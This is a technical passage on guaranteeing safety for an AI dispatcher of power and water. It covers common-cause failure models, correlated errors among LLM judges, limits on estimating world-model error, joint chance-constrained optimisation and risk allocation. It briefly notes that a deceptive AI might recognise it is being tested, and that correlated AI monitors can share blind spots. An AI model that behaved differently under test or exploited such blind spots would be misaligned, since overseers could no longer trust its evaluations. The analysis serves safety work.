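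Majority voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left those that several shared. An operator can expect a second world model to work in much the same way.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have had to put a number on this for decades, because common causes are the main reason that redundant safety systems in power stations turn out to be unavailable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. The simplest way to calculate with them is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components together. (Engineers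 call this fraction β. Here it is b, to keep it apart from the chance that a verification misleads.)

If each of two components fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about

bq + [(1 − b)q]².

For two world models with q = 0.5% and b = 10%, this is 0.05% + 0.002% = 0.052%. The second model makes the guarantee about ten times more reliable, whereas the factor would be 200 if the models' errors were independent. Adding more models would bring almost no further gain, because the shared 0.05% remains.

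The same split works for the parties' constraints. If a fraction b of each party's risk q comes from a cause that hits everyone, then

P(at least one fails) ≤ bq + m(1 − b)q, and P(all fail) ≥ bq.

With q = 0.5%, b = 50% and twenty parties, the first formula gives 5.25%, as the pairwise overlaps did for the faulty main line. The second gives 0.25% for everything failing at once.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables all twenty, when it may disable only three. US nuclear risk analyses mostly use refinements (the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models) that have separate parameters for the failure of two, three or more components. Analysts estimate these parameters from the operating records of many plants. Nobody has comparable records for world models. An operator who picks b = 10% for two world models is guessing, but even a guess is better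 than implicitly assuming b = 0.

### When AI models judge the constraints

Some constraints can't be checked with a measuring instrument. A residents' association might require that the bathing spot never look polluted, and a tenants' group that notices about power cuts never mislead anyone. The dispatcher would need learned classifiers, probably large language models, to recognise a breach. If one model judges the constraints of six parties, they all share the assumption that it has no blind spots, and the probability that this assumption is false belongs in the sum of the δ_k. Recent measurements suggest that giving each party a model from a different company is a poor solution.

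*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, had no publicly known connection but agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer who wanted two different judges could in effect have bought the same one twice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the agreement among models that answered a question wrongly was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

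These figures describe which mistake two models make once both are wrong. A safety bound needs to know how often both are wrong in the first place. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Majority votes of 100 people supplied the correct answers. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges carry about as much information as

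k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. Kohli found φ = 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. However many such judges one adds, the figure can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The same data show both sides of shared failure at a fixed expected number of errors, which was 2.9 per item:

| Out of 1,000 items | Measured | If the judges erred independently |
|---|---|---|
| No judge wrong | 290 | about 29 |
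| All nine wrong | 51 | fewer than 1 |

People often disagree about such sentences, but judges making errors on the same ambiguous items explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli estimated this by grouping the items by how much the human answers varied.

Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. These three models' errors were nearly uncorrelated with those of small open-weight models (0.07). However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed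 panel of eleven models was less accurate than the three strong ones alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

None of these studies looked at safety constraints, so the exact correlations won't carry over to the district. But the direction of the correlations is consistent enough that a verifier should never multiply the miss rates of two AI judges without direct evidence about the inputs on which both fail. The bound by Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoids this multiplication because it holds for any correlation between classifiers. It still needs a correct miss rate for each classifier, which they propose to bound from trials on representative data. They also assume that an attacker can't influence when the classifiers fail. Every constraint the classifiers judge shares that assumption, so it too belongs among the δ_k.

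### Can anyone estimate δ?

A natural way to estimate δ is to use an auditing firm's records of how often earlier world models that passed its checks turned out to be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of such models are wrong, the firm would need to have followed about 600 of them with no failures. If it had followed 200 and found one wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 2.4%. The district's model may also differ from the earlier ones in ways that make their error rate a poor guide to δ.

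Software engineers ran into the same limit. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, whether there is one version or several. At aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, a test without failures would have to last more than 300,000 years. They argued that experiments can't show that versions fail independently when failures are this rare, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify taking independence as an axiom.

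Delgrange questions world models directly. Many methods for verifying a learning agent assume an accurate, explicit model of whatever matters for safety. That assumption fails in open-ended settings, where guarantees are needed most. Estimates of a model's error don't solve this problem, because they often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution, but the agent encounters new situations as its policy changes.

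Dalrymple and colleagues answer that testing without a model also relies on a strong assumption, that the test inputs resemble those met in use. They expect this assumption to fail, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations and a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested. An explicit model at least lets others see and criticise the assumptions. The model can also be inaccurate, as long as it errs by overestimating danger, for example by allowing a wider range of demand than anyone has seen. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

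This is a good reply to anyone who would rather rely on tests, but it doesn't show that δ is small. Bridge builders could rely on physics that stays the same from one bridge to the next. The voltage at the factory can be modelled in the same way, but residents may change how they use power once they learn that an AI sets the supply. A pessimistic range protects only against variation in quantities that the modeller thought to include, so it would cover an unusually hot day but not a pipe left out of the model.

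δ for a whole world model is therefore a judgement, and a certificate should present it as one. For the district, that means stating the bound that follows if W is right, listing the assumptions behind W with the evidence for each, and leaving the sum open: "at most 0.5% plus δ". A party that trusts the auditors' 0.5% will read this as 1%. A more sceptical one can put in 3% and ask for its own generator.

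Monitoring can limit the damage from some errors. Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep comparing the model with the world and treat rarely observed parts of the environment as uncertified. If demand drifts away from W over several weeks, this check can switch control to a simpler policy before many constraints fail, but it gives no warning the first time a gate jams.

A search through thousands of policies tends to pick one whose risk the world model W understates, and this problem grows with the effort put into the search. For example, Delgrange's warehouse robot preferred the shortcut because its model had no forklifts there. Since δ is the chance that the bounds are false for the policy actually in use, auditors should judge it after the search, for the policy the search produced. The operator can also keep a second model out of the search and use it only to check the chosen policy,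 though the two models probably share some mistakes.

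## Finding a policy that satisfies a joint chance constraint

The district's operator wants the cheapest policy that keeps the chance of any breach at or below 1%. Someone has to find that policy before a verifier can check it.

Describe a policy by a list of adjustable numbers, x, such as the water to release each hour and the battery charge to hold in reserve. Let ξ stand for everything the dispatcher can't control, including rain, demand and breakdowns. For each party i, let g_i(x, ξ) be the amount by which the run misses that party's limit. A positive value is a breach and a negative value is spare room. With individual chance constraints, the operator has to solve

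minimise cost(x) subject to P(g_i(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε_i for every i.

With a joint chance constraint, the problem becomes

minimise cost(x) subject to P(g_i(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every i) ≥ 1 − ε.

Only the position of "for every i" has changed, but the joint problem is much harder to solve.

### Why one limit is easy and twenty are hard

Charnes and Cooper set out the idea in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) as a way to plan industrial operations over time when the future is uncertain. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) describes problems from which all random elements can be eliminated.

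The river authority's limit is one of these. With the Gaussian flow error from the earlier example, it becomes a minimum for the planned flow x:

x ≥ 3 + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_i) × 0.1.

The right-hand side is a constant that the operator can calculate before the search begins, so the chance constraint is now an ordinary linear limit. If the error grows with the decision, as when each pump's output is uncertain by a fixed percentage, the limit is curved, but standard solvers still handle it quickly.

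A joint constraint has no such formula. Let s_i(x) be the spare room that policy x leaves party i when nothing goes wrong, and let f be the joint density of the twenty errors. The probability that every error stays within its room is

∫ … ∫ f(e_1, …, e_20) de_1 … de_20, with each e_i running from −∞ to s_i(x).

Evaluating this on a grid with 100 points per error would take 10⁴⁰ evaluations, and the search would have to repeat them for every candidate policy. In 1973, *On Chance Constrained Programming Problems with Joint Constraints* noted that no efficient numerical method existed for normally distributed errors. Alan Genz published fast integration codes in the early 1990s. *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* (Guigues and Henrion, 2016) reports that these codes made it possible to solve problems with up to a few hundred random quantities.

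The search also needs the set of permitted policies to be convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted policies is also permitted. Otherwise a solver that improves a policy step by step can get stuck far from the best one. Suppose release gates A and B each jam on 0.8% of days, and each jam breaks a constraint unless that gate has a full backup ready. Backing up either gate alone leaves a risk of 0.8%, which meets the 1% limit. An equal blend of these two policies gives each gate half a backup, which protects against neither jam and leaves a risk of 1.6%, so the blend is not permitted.

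Miller and Wagner first put several limits under one probability, in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). They found that the joint probability is often unsuitable for convex optimisation, but that its logarithm is suitable in an important class of problems where only the limits are random. For example, when the errors are independent, the joint probability is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum. This approach fails when normally distributed random quantities multiply the decisions, as with the uncertain pumps.

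In the early 1970s, András Prékopa extended the result to errors that depend on one another. The permitted set is convex if the errors have a log-concave distribution and the limits are linear in the decisions and the errors. A log-concave distribution is one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the normal or the uniform. The result doesn't cover a gate that either works or jams, because the gate's state doesn't have such a distribution.

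A solver needs the permitted set to be convex and the probability of meeting the constraints to be computable. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) called this combination rare. Even for a single linear constraint with uniformly distributed coefficients, no fast algorithm can compute the probability to high accuracy unless P = NP, although the permitted set is convex for any risk below 50%.

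### One constraint on the worst margin

All twenty limits hold exactly when the worst of them holds. So define the worst margin

G(x, ξ) = max(g_1(x, ξ), …, g_m(x, ξ)),

and the joint constraint becomes a single one, P(G(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε. For the district, the 99th percentile of G must be at most zero.

This makes the problem shorter to write but no easier to solve. The maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian, so the formula that worked for the river no longer applies. G also has a kink wherever the worst-off party changes, say from the hospital to the river authority, and solvers that rely on smooth slopes work poorly there. If each g_i is convex in x, G is also convex in x for any given weather and demand, but a percentile of G may not be, as the two gates show.

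The margins also have different units, megawatts for the hospital and cubic metres per second for the river. The chance constraint depends only on the sign of G, so multiplying each margin by any positive weight doesn't affect the constraint. The weights do affect methods that use the size of G.

### Four routes to an answer

A toy world model with 1,000 equally likely days helps to compare the methods. A battery reserve of R megawatts protects all twenty parties, and every constraint fails on a day when the power shortage exceeds R. The ten worst shortages are 30, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7 megawatts, and the next worst is 6. A joint limit of 1% allows ten bad days, so the smallest reserve that meets the limit is 6 megawatts.

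**Splitting the joint constraint.** The operator can give each party its own chance constraint, with permitted risks that add up to 1%. By the union bound, any policy that meets all of these constraints also meets the joint constraint. However the operator divides the 1%, at least one of the twenty parties gets 0.05% or less, which is at most half a day in 1,000. That party's constraint is therefore not allowed to fail on any day, so the reserve must be 30 megawatts. This method is so cautious here because all the constraints fail together.

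One way to satisfy the joint constraint is to limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of G at level ε, which is the average of G over the worst share ε of outcomes. For the district, the operator requires G to average at most zero over the worst 1% of days. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the mildest of those days must be free of breaches, and the joint constraint holds. In the toy model, the ten worst shortages average 10.9 megawatts, so the reserve must be 10.9 megawatts.

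The usual formula for CVaR is

CVaR(G) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(G − τ, 0)] / ε }.

This is convex in x if the limits are, and it becomes a linear program when the limits are linear and the scenarios are given as a list. Nemirovski and Shapiro explained why CVaR is a natural choice. The probability of a breach is the average of a step function that equals 1 when G is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing the step with a convex, non-decreasing function that never lies below it gives a safe approximation. The tightest such function is a hinge, which is flat and then rises in a straight line, and it leads to CVaR.

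CVaR is conservative because it depends on the size of a breach. If the worst shortage were 130 megawatts instead of 30, the required reserve would rise from 10.9 to 20.9 megawatts, while the joint constraint would still require only 6. An operator who cares about severity may want the larger reserve. *From CVaR to Uncertainty Set* (2010) proposed a joint approximation related to CVaR bounds. In a network resource allocation problem, it improved the result by 8–12% or more over splitting the constraint.

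**Satisfying every sampled scenario.** The world model usually has too many possible days to list, so the solver works with a sample. The scenario approach draws N days at random and requires every constraint to hold on all of them. If the 1,000 days were such a sample, the reserve would again be 30 megawatts. An unlucky sample can make the reserve too small, but with only one number to choose, the probability that the true risk exceeds 1% is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

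A policy with more adjustable numbers can fit the sample more closely, so it needs more scenarios. Using the formula then available, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculated that a policy with 200 adjustable numbers would need 285,063 scenarios for a 1% risk and a 1% chance of a misleading sample.

**Letting some scenarios fail.** Sample average approximation (SAA) permits a share ε of the N sampled days to fail. Each day s gets a variable z_s that is 1 if the day may fail and 0 if it may not. With a large constant M, the conditions are

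g_i(x, ξ_s) ≤ M·z_s for every party i and day s, and z_1 + … + z_N ≤ εN.

One variable per day covers all twenty parties. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten days out of 1,000, and an exact solver may have to check many of them. A faster method replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth approximation and improves the policy step by step, but it may stop before finding the best one.

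SAA gives the correct reserve, 6 megawatts, if the 1,000 days are all the days that could occur. If they are a sample, the reserve it gives isn't reliably safe. For continuously distributed shortages, the true risk would exceed 1% in about 58% of samples. To make the reserve safe, the operator has to permit fewer failures in the sample or test the result on days outside it.

| Route | Reserve in the toy model | Is the answer safe? |
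|---|---|---|
| Split by the union bound | 30 MW | Yes, if each individual constraint holds |
| CVaR of the worst margin | 10.9 MW | Yes, if computed from the full distribution |
| Every scenario must hold | 30 MW | Yes, except with a small, known probability |
| A share ε may fail | 6 MW | Only after a stricter threshold or a fresh test |

### When a safe method finds nothing

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) proved in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* that the union bound and CVaR can both perform arbitrarily poorly, and that neither is always better. Two cases modelled on their examples show how this happens. In both, the district's battery supplies 7 megawatts, a fault causes a 10-megawatt shortage, and the permitted joint risk is 1%.

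| | Fault on 0.8% of days, hospital only | Fault on 0.6% of days, hospital and factory |
|---|---|---|
| True joint risk | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Union bound | 0.8%, accepted | 0.6% + 0.6% = 1.2%, rejected |
| Average of G over the worst 1% of days | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = +1 MW, rejected | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1 MW, accepted |

Both policies meet the target, but each method rejects one of them. If the district can't get a larger battery, the method that rejects the policy reports that no solution exists.

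Chen and colleagues also studied a method called ALSO-X. For a given budget, it finds the policy with the smallest expected overshoot of the limits and checks that policy's violation probability. It lowers the budget if the policy passes and raises it otherwise. In one of their examples, ALSO-X finds the best policy while the other two methods find none, but in another, only ALSO-X fails.

Their proofs concern constraints that must hold for every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data. The failures persist even as the data grow and that distance shrinks to zero. CVaR does much better if the modeller knows only the means and covariances. Earlier work they cite showed that it is exact in that case if the margins have the right weights, but finding those weights is a hard problem.

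A safe method may find no policy even when the parties' demands are compatible, so the operator should try another method before asking the hospital to loosen its limit.

### Tests on power grids

Peña-Ordieres and colleagues compared the scenario approach with a smoothed version of SAA. They used standard grids of 14, 57 and 118 nodes with normally distributed loads, allowed a joint risk of 5%, and drew ten samples for each case. The smoothed method used 100 scenarios per sample, while the scenario approach used between about 500 and several thousand.

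| Grid | Samples solved by the scenario approach | How often its solutions met all limits | Extra cost over the smoothed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 3 of 10 | 99.3% | 17% |
| 57 nodes | 9 of 10 | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| 118 nodes, small fluctuations | 10 of 10 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 118 nodes, large fluctuations | 7 of 10 | 99.6% | 5.1% |

The scenario approach used less than a seventh of its allowed risk. It also found no solution in 11 of 40 cases, because no single dispatch could handle every scenario in the sample. The smoothed method always returned a dispatch. All but one of these dispatches met the limits in 95.0% of test scenarios, and the other did so in 92.1%. The results are this close to 95% partly because the method's last step shifts the threshold until a separate estimate of the probability equals 95%. The scenario approach was far faster on the two smaller grids, taking well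 under a second.

Ignoring uncertainty was much worse than either method. On the 118-node grid with large fluctuations, the cheapest dispatch for the forecast loads met all limits in only 6% of test scenarios.

### Tests on a chain of dams

Cohn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, enforced a joint constraint directly. They simulated a year of hourly decisions for four dams on the lower Columbia River, where all four reservoirs had to stay within their volume limits. Their algorithm relies on Prékopa's convexity result and works as follows:

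1. Find the best schedule without the joint constraint.
2. Draw a line from it to a schedule known to be safe, which releases as little water as possible.
3. Find the point on the line where the joint probability, computed with Genz's code, exactly equals the target.
4. Add a linear limit that touches the permitted set at that point and excludes the unsafe schedule.
5. Solve again, and repeat until the schedule stops changing.

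The algorithm approaches the permitted set from outside, so its final schedule may exceed the permitted risk by a small tolerance.

For comparison, Cohn and colleagues used the union bound to give each reservoir's upper and lower limits an equal share of the risk. The direct method met the joint target in more hours of the year at every reliability level they tried, probably because the union bound's stricter individual limits more often left no permissible schedule. The direct method took longer to compute each 24-hour plan, at 121 milliseconds against 24 with four dams and 1,889 against 89 with twelve, but it was still fast enough for hourly decisions.

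The study also modelled how the dispatcher's decisions change the uncertainty, as they do in the district. Large releases upstream make the flow downstream harder to forecast. With the full model, the total volume by which reservoirs fell below their lower limits was 13% to 34% smaller than with a model that ignored this effect. To keep each problem convex, the algorithm holds the size of the forecast errors fixed while it solves, then updates it from the actual release.

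### Separating the search from the check

SAA puts every scenario into the optimisation, which makes it slow and lets the solver exploit quirks of the sample. In October 2026, Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, proposed taking the scenarios out. Their method, ACCESS, has three stages:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios, and build a small problem around each one. Two settings control the problem: how much to tighten the limits, and how far to move from average conditions towards the scenario.
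2. For each scenario, try 15 combinations of the settings, test the resulting solutions on 10,000 other scenarios, and keep the best one that passes.
3. Test the 1,000 finalists on a million fresh scenarios, and choose the best that passes.

The finalists don't depend on the last million scenarios, so a simple correction lets the test results give a guarantee. Certifying a joint probability of 99% with a 5% chance of error requires the chosen solution to pass in about 99.22% of the test scenarios.

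Dumouchelle and colleagues ran 1,200 test problems with three to ten joint constraints. In the largest "knapsack" problems, the solver picks the most valuable of 100 items while ten resources, each with uncertain use, stay within capacity. With a permitted joint risk of 1%, 20 such problems gave these results:

| Method | Problems where the solution met the limit | Average value lost against the best known solution | Time |
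|---|---|---|---|
| SAA with 1,000 scenarios | 0 of 20 | – | 1 hour (time limit) |
| CVaR for each constraint, risk split equally | 7 of 20 | 0.89% | 156 s |
| Gaussian margins, risk split equally | 20 of 20 | 2.05% | 111 s |
| ACCESS | 19 of 20 | 0.00% | 129 s |
| ACCESS with the guarantee | 20 of 20 | 0.27% | 129 s |

(The times are averages over three risk levels, and the value lost is averaged over the solutions that met the limit.)

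CVaR failed here in 13 of 20 problems, although it is supposed to be safe. Each of the ten constraints got a share of 0.1%, which is one scenario in 1,000, so the "average of the worst outcomes" was just a single sampled outcome. This version also applied CVaR to each constraint separately, so we can infer little from the test about CVaR of the worst margin.

On the problems with Gaussian uncertainty, the certified version of ACCESS always met the limit and lost at most 0.64% on average in any setting, while the Gaussian margins lost 1.6% to 7.5%. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged splitting the risk, because the same random quantities drove all the constraints in a problem, so breaches tended to coincide. On small problems, the Gaussian margins took less than two seconds on average, while ACCESS needed more than a minute on a powerful machine. ACCESS is practical only if the one-scenario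 problem takes little compute to solve.

### A day of decisions

The risk limit in the hydropower study applies to each hour separately. Guigues and Henrion describe a reservoir whose best policy kept the water level within bounds with 90% probability in each interval, but with only 32% probability over the whole period. The district's promise covers all 288 decisions in a day and all twenty parties, so the joint constraint must cover them all too.

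Göttlich, Kolb and Lux (2021), in *Chance-constrained optimal inflow control in hyperbolic supply systems with uncertain demand*, compared the two kinds of guarantee for an energy supplier. Limiting the risk at each moment reduces to setting a simple minimum supply, as with the river. Limiting the risk over the whole interval requires the distribution of the first time that demand exceeds supply, which is much harder to compute.

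The dispatcher can also respond to events, so x should be a rule for reacting to the weather and demand seen so far rather than a fixed timetable. Because there are infinitely many possible rules, Guigues and Henrion consider only rules that are linear in past observations, such as "release the planned amount plus 40% of any extra inflow". They mention a study that used a more flexible method, which could handle only three or four time steps, but the best policies in that study were clearly not linear.

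Another option is to solve the problem again every hour with the latest forecasts, as Cohn and colleagues do. An operator with a daily target then has to keep track of the risk across the day, because allowing a fresh 1% for the remaining hours each time can push the day's total far above 1%.

Reinforcement learning avoids solving an optimisation problem during operation. A neural network learns the policy by trial and error over many simulated days, with rewards for low cost. Cohn and colleagues point out that such policies make fast decisions but have no explicit guarantee of staying within reservoir limits at a given reliability.

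Safe reinforcement learning often limits the expected total number of violations. Let B be the number of five-minute steps in a day on which at least one constraint is broken. The training algorithm enforces E[B] ≤ c by penalizing the policy for each such step. It raises the penalty while the average of B is above c and lowers it when the average is below.

The joint promise is instead P(B ≥ 1) ≤ ε. As with the expected number of broken constraints, a limit of c = 0.01 would be safe. But a two-hour breach counts 24 times, once for every five minutes. If all breaches last that long, c = 0.01 permits breaches on only 0.04% of days. An operator who raises c to 0.24 to compensate may get a policy that breaks a constraint for five minutes on 24% of days.

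The mismatch disappears if the policy's state records whether any constraint has been broken that day, and the algorithm counts only the first breach. The daily total is then 0 or 1, and its expected value is exactly the joint violation probability. Many algorithms discount later steps by default, and this must be turned off. With a discount of 1% per step, a breach just before midnight would count only about 6% as much as one at the start of the day.

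Penalising only the first breach gives the policy few breaches to learn from near the 1% target, because about 99 of every 100 simulated days contain none. It also leaves later breaches on the same day unpenalised. If the hospital's constraint fails at nine in the morning, the day already counts as bad, and the policy can save money by neglecting the other nineteen parties until midnight. This behaviour is optimal for the joint problem as written, so it isn't a flaw in the learning algorithm. The operator can prevent it by keeping a smaller penalty on later breaches, or by adding individual caps or a limit on the number of constraints that fail together.

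Training brings the average violation close to the limit but doesn't prove that the final policy meets it. The last stage of ACCESS could prove this, since its correction works for any candidates, including neural networks, that are chosen without looking at the test scenarios. With 1,000 candidates and a million fresh simulated days, a policy that fails on no more than about 0.78% of those days would qualify for the 1% target, with a 5% chance of error. That test involves 288 million dispatch decisions per candidate, so it requires a fast simulator or a much shorter list of candidates.

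## Dividing the permitted risk among the parties

To split a joint constraint with the union bound, the operator must choose shares ε_1, …, ε_20 that add up to at most 1%. A party's share is the highest probability with which the dispatcher may violate that party's constraint, so a larger share protects the party less and gives the dispatcher more freedom.

### When equal shares waste risk

Equal shares give each of the twenty parties 0.05%. Suppose only three constraints bind, meaning that the dispatcher could find a cheaper plan without them. The other seventeen have so much room that they are practically never violated. Their shares add up to 0.85%, and the dispatcher gets no benefit from it. If the operator moves that risk to the three binding constraints, each gets 0.33%, and its Gaussian margin falls from 3.29 to 2.71 standard deviations. The seventeen parties lose nothing, because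 a smaller share gives them a stricter guarantee.

Spreading the permitted risk evenly over time can also waste it. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016), a set of MIT course notes, describes a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of crashing. Staying in the middle on the straight and cutting close at the corner is faster than keeping the same distance from the walls all the way round, because the same risk saves more time at the corner. The dispatcher might likewise take most of its risk during the evening peak and almost none at three in the morning.

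### Two parties and one percent

Equal shares can be inefficient even when every constraint binds, because protecting one party may cost more than protecting another. Let parties A and B share an allowance of 1%, with Gaussian errors. Each standard deviation of margin costs the operator 10 a day for A and 1 a day for B, so the operator wants to minimise

10 · Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_A) + 1 · Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_B), with ε_A + ε_B = 1%.

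With equal shares, both margins are 2.58 standard deviations, and the cost is 11 × 2.576 = 28.3. From there, an extra 0.01 percentage points of risk would save 0.069 at A but only 0.0069 at B, so it pays to move risk from B to A. It stops paying when the last bit of risk saves the same amount at both:

10/φ(z_A) = 1/φ(z_B),

where z_A and z_B are the margins and φ is the normal density.

| | A's share | B's share | A's margin | B's margin | Daily cost |
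|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50% | 0.50% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 28.3 |
| Cheapest split | 0.93% | 0.07% | 2.35 | 3.19 | 26.7 |

The operator saves almost 6%. A can now expect 3.4 bad days a year instead of 1.8, while B can expect one about every four years. A's protection gets weaker only because protecting A is expensive, and the calculation leaves out how much a breach hurts either party.

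The best split also depends on what the modeller assumes about the errors. If only their mean and variance are known, giving B very little of the permitted risk costs more, and the best split is 0.82% for A and 0.18% for B. This split costs 14% less than equal shares, although both cost about five times as much as under the Gaussian assumption.

### Iterative risk allocation

With many constraints, the operator needs a procedure for finding good shares. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proposed one that needs only an ordinary solver:

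1. Give every constraint an equal share.
2. Convert each share into a margin, and find the cheapest plan that respects all the margins.
3. Call a constraint active if the plan goes right up to its tightened limit, and inactive if there is room left.
4. Lower each inactive constraint's share part of the way towards the violation probability that the plan actually gives it.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the active constraints.
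6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer falls, or when the constraints are all active or all inactive.

The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because the current plan is still allowed after step 4 and step 5 only loosens limits.

In the district, suppose step 4 closes 30% of the gap each round. The first round cuts the seventeen idle shares from 0.05% to 0.035% and raises the other three from 0.05% to 0.135%. If the same constraints stay active, the three have about 0.325% each after ten rounds.

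Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 random problems. In each, a controller had to keep a moving object between two limits for ten time steps with as little effort as possible, and the joint risk could be at most 5%. They compared it with a general-purpose search for the best shares (the subgradient method, stopped after 300 rounds), a method that plans against sampled disturbances, and an older bound that encloses the errors in an ellipsoid. The averages were:

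| Method | Control effort | Time | Actual joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 0.33 s | 3.8% |
| Subgradient search, shrinking steps | 0.098 | 26.4 s | 1.8% |
| Sampled disturbances | 0.096 | 212 s | 2.8% |
| Ellipsoid bound | 0.350 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |

The comparison leaves out equal shares, so it doesn't tell us how much of the advantage comes from moving the risk around.

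The method can also miss the optimum. In the two-party example, both constraints are active from the start, so it stops in the first round and keeps the equal split at 28.3. Ono and Williams knew this, but in their tests the method rarely did worse than the subgradient search, and then only slightly. They also proved that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the errors are Gaussian, the system is linear, the cost is convex and the total risk is at most 50%. When these conditions hold, an operator with many active constraints can give the shares to a convex solver as extra variables.

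### A price for risk

Ono and Williams later found a way to compare what risk is worth to different users. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2010), they consider a tanker that drops water on a forest fire and a second aircraft that observes the fire. The mission fails if either is lost. Flying low helps both aircraft, but it helps the tanker more, so the tanker should get more of the permitted risk.

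Their algorithm finds the split through a simulated market. A coordinator announces a price p for risk. Each agent works out which share ε_i minimises its own cost plus the payment, J_i(ε_i) + pε_i, and reports that share as its demand. The coordinator raises the price if the demands add up to more than the allowance and lowers it if they add up to less. For parties A and B, with an allowance of 1%:

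| Price per percentage point | A's demand | B's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.08% | 0.15% | 2.23% |
| 6.0 | 0.59% | 0.05% | 0.63% |
| 4.0 | 0.93% | 0.07% | 1.00% |

The market reaches the lowest-cost split, which the iterative method missed. At the final price, a small increase in permitted risk would reduce every agent's cost by the same amount. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009), the technical report behind the paper, shows that this condition guarantees the lowest total cost if each agent's cost is convex.

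Economists usually model such a market by changing the price in proportion to the excess demand, which can be slow or fail to settle. Ono and Williams used a root-finding procedure called Brent's method instead. It converges as long as total demand changes continuously with the price. They timed three approaches on ten random problems of each size:

| Agents | One central problem | Market, proportional price changes | Market, Brent's method |
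|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

The agents in the two markets computed in parallel, and Ono and Williams didn't count communication delays, so the comparison somewhat favours the markets.

The agents exchange only prices and demands, which would suit parties who want to keep their constraints private. The method in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (Almen and Dentcheva, 2025) also lets units with confidential information operate with little exchange of data, and it requires a fair allocation of risk.

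The market doesn't carry over directly to the district, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the agents' constraints aren't coupled, but the hospital and the river authority depend on the same reservoir, so the operator would need a price for water as well as one for risk. Second, an aircraft that buys risk benefits by flying lower, whereas in the district the operator saves the money and the hospital has to start its generators. A hospital bidding for itself would buy no risk, however low the price. The "agents" should therefore be parts of the dispatcher's own planning problem, one for each party, and the operator has to get the parties' consent separately.

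### Reallocating risk during operation

The best way to split the risk can change over time. In predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, point out that shares fixed in advance stay the same whether a vehicle is next to an obstacle or far away from it. Their controller chooses new shares every time it plans.

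The controller also picks one of 125 precomputed feedback laws, which determine how strongly it will correct deviations from the plan. A stronger correction can narrow the spread of the errors and so reduce the margin needed for a given share of the risk. The margin is the spread multiplied by Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_i), so the problem isn't convex when the controller can vary both factors freely. Barbosa and Löfberg represented the choice of law with binary variables and replaced the normal quantile function with a conservative approximation that standard solvers can handle.

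They simulated a vehicle that planned ten steps ahead with a total risk of at most 15%. With an obstacle in the way, trying all 125 laws one by one took an average of 224 seconds per decision. Their three versions took 0.35, 4.9 and 9.2 seconds. These times come from a single simulated journey, and they didn't measure how much online allocation saves compared with fixed shares.

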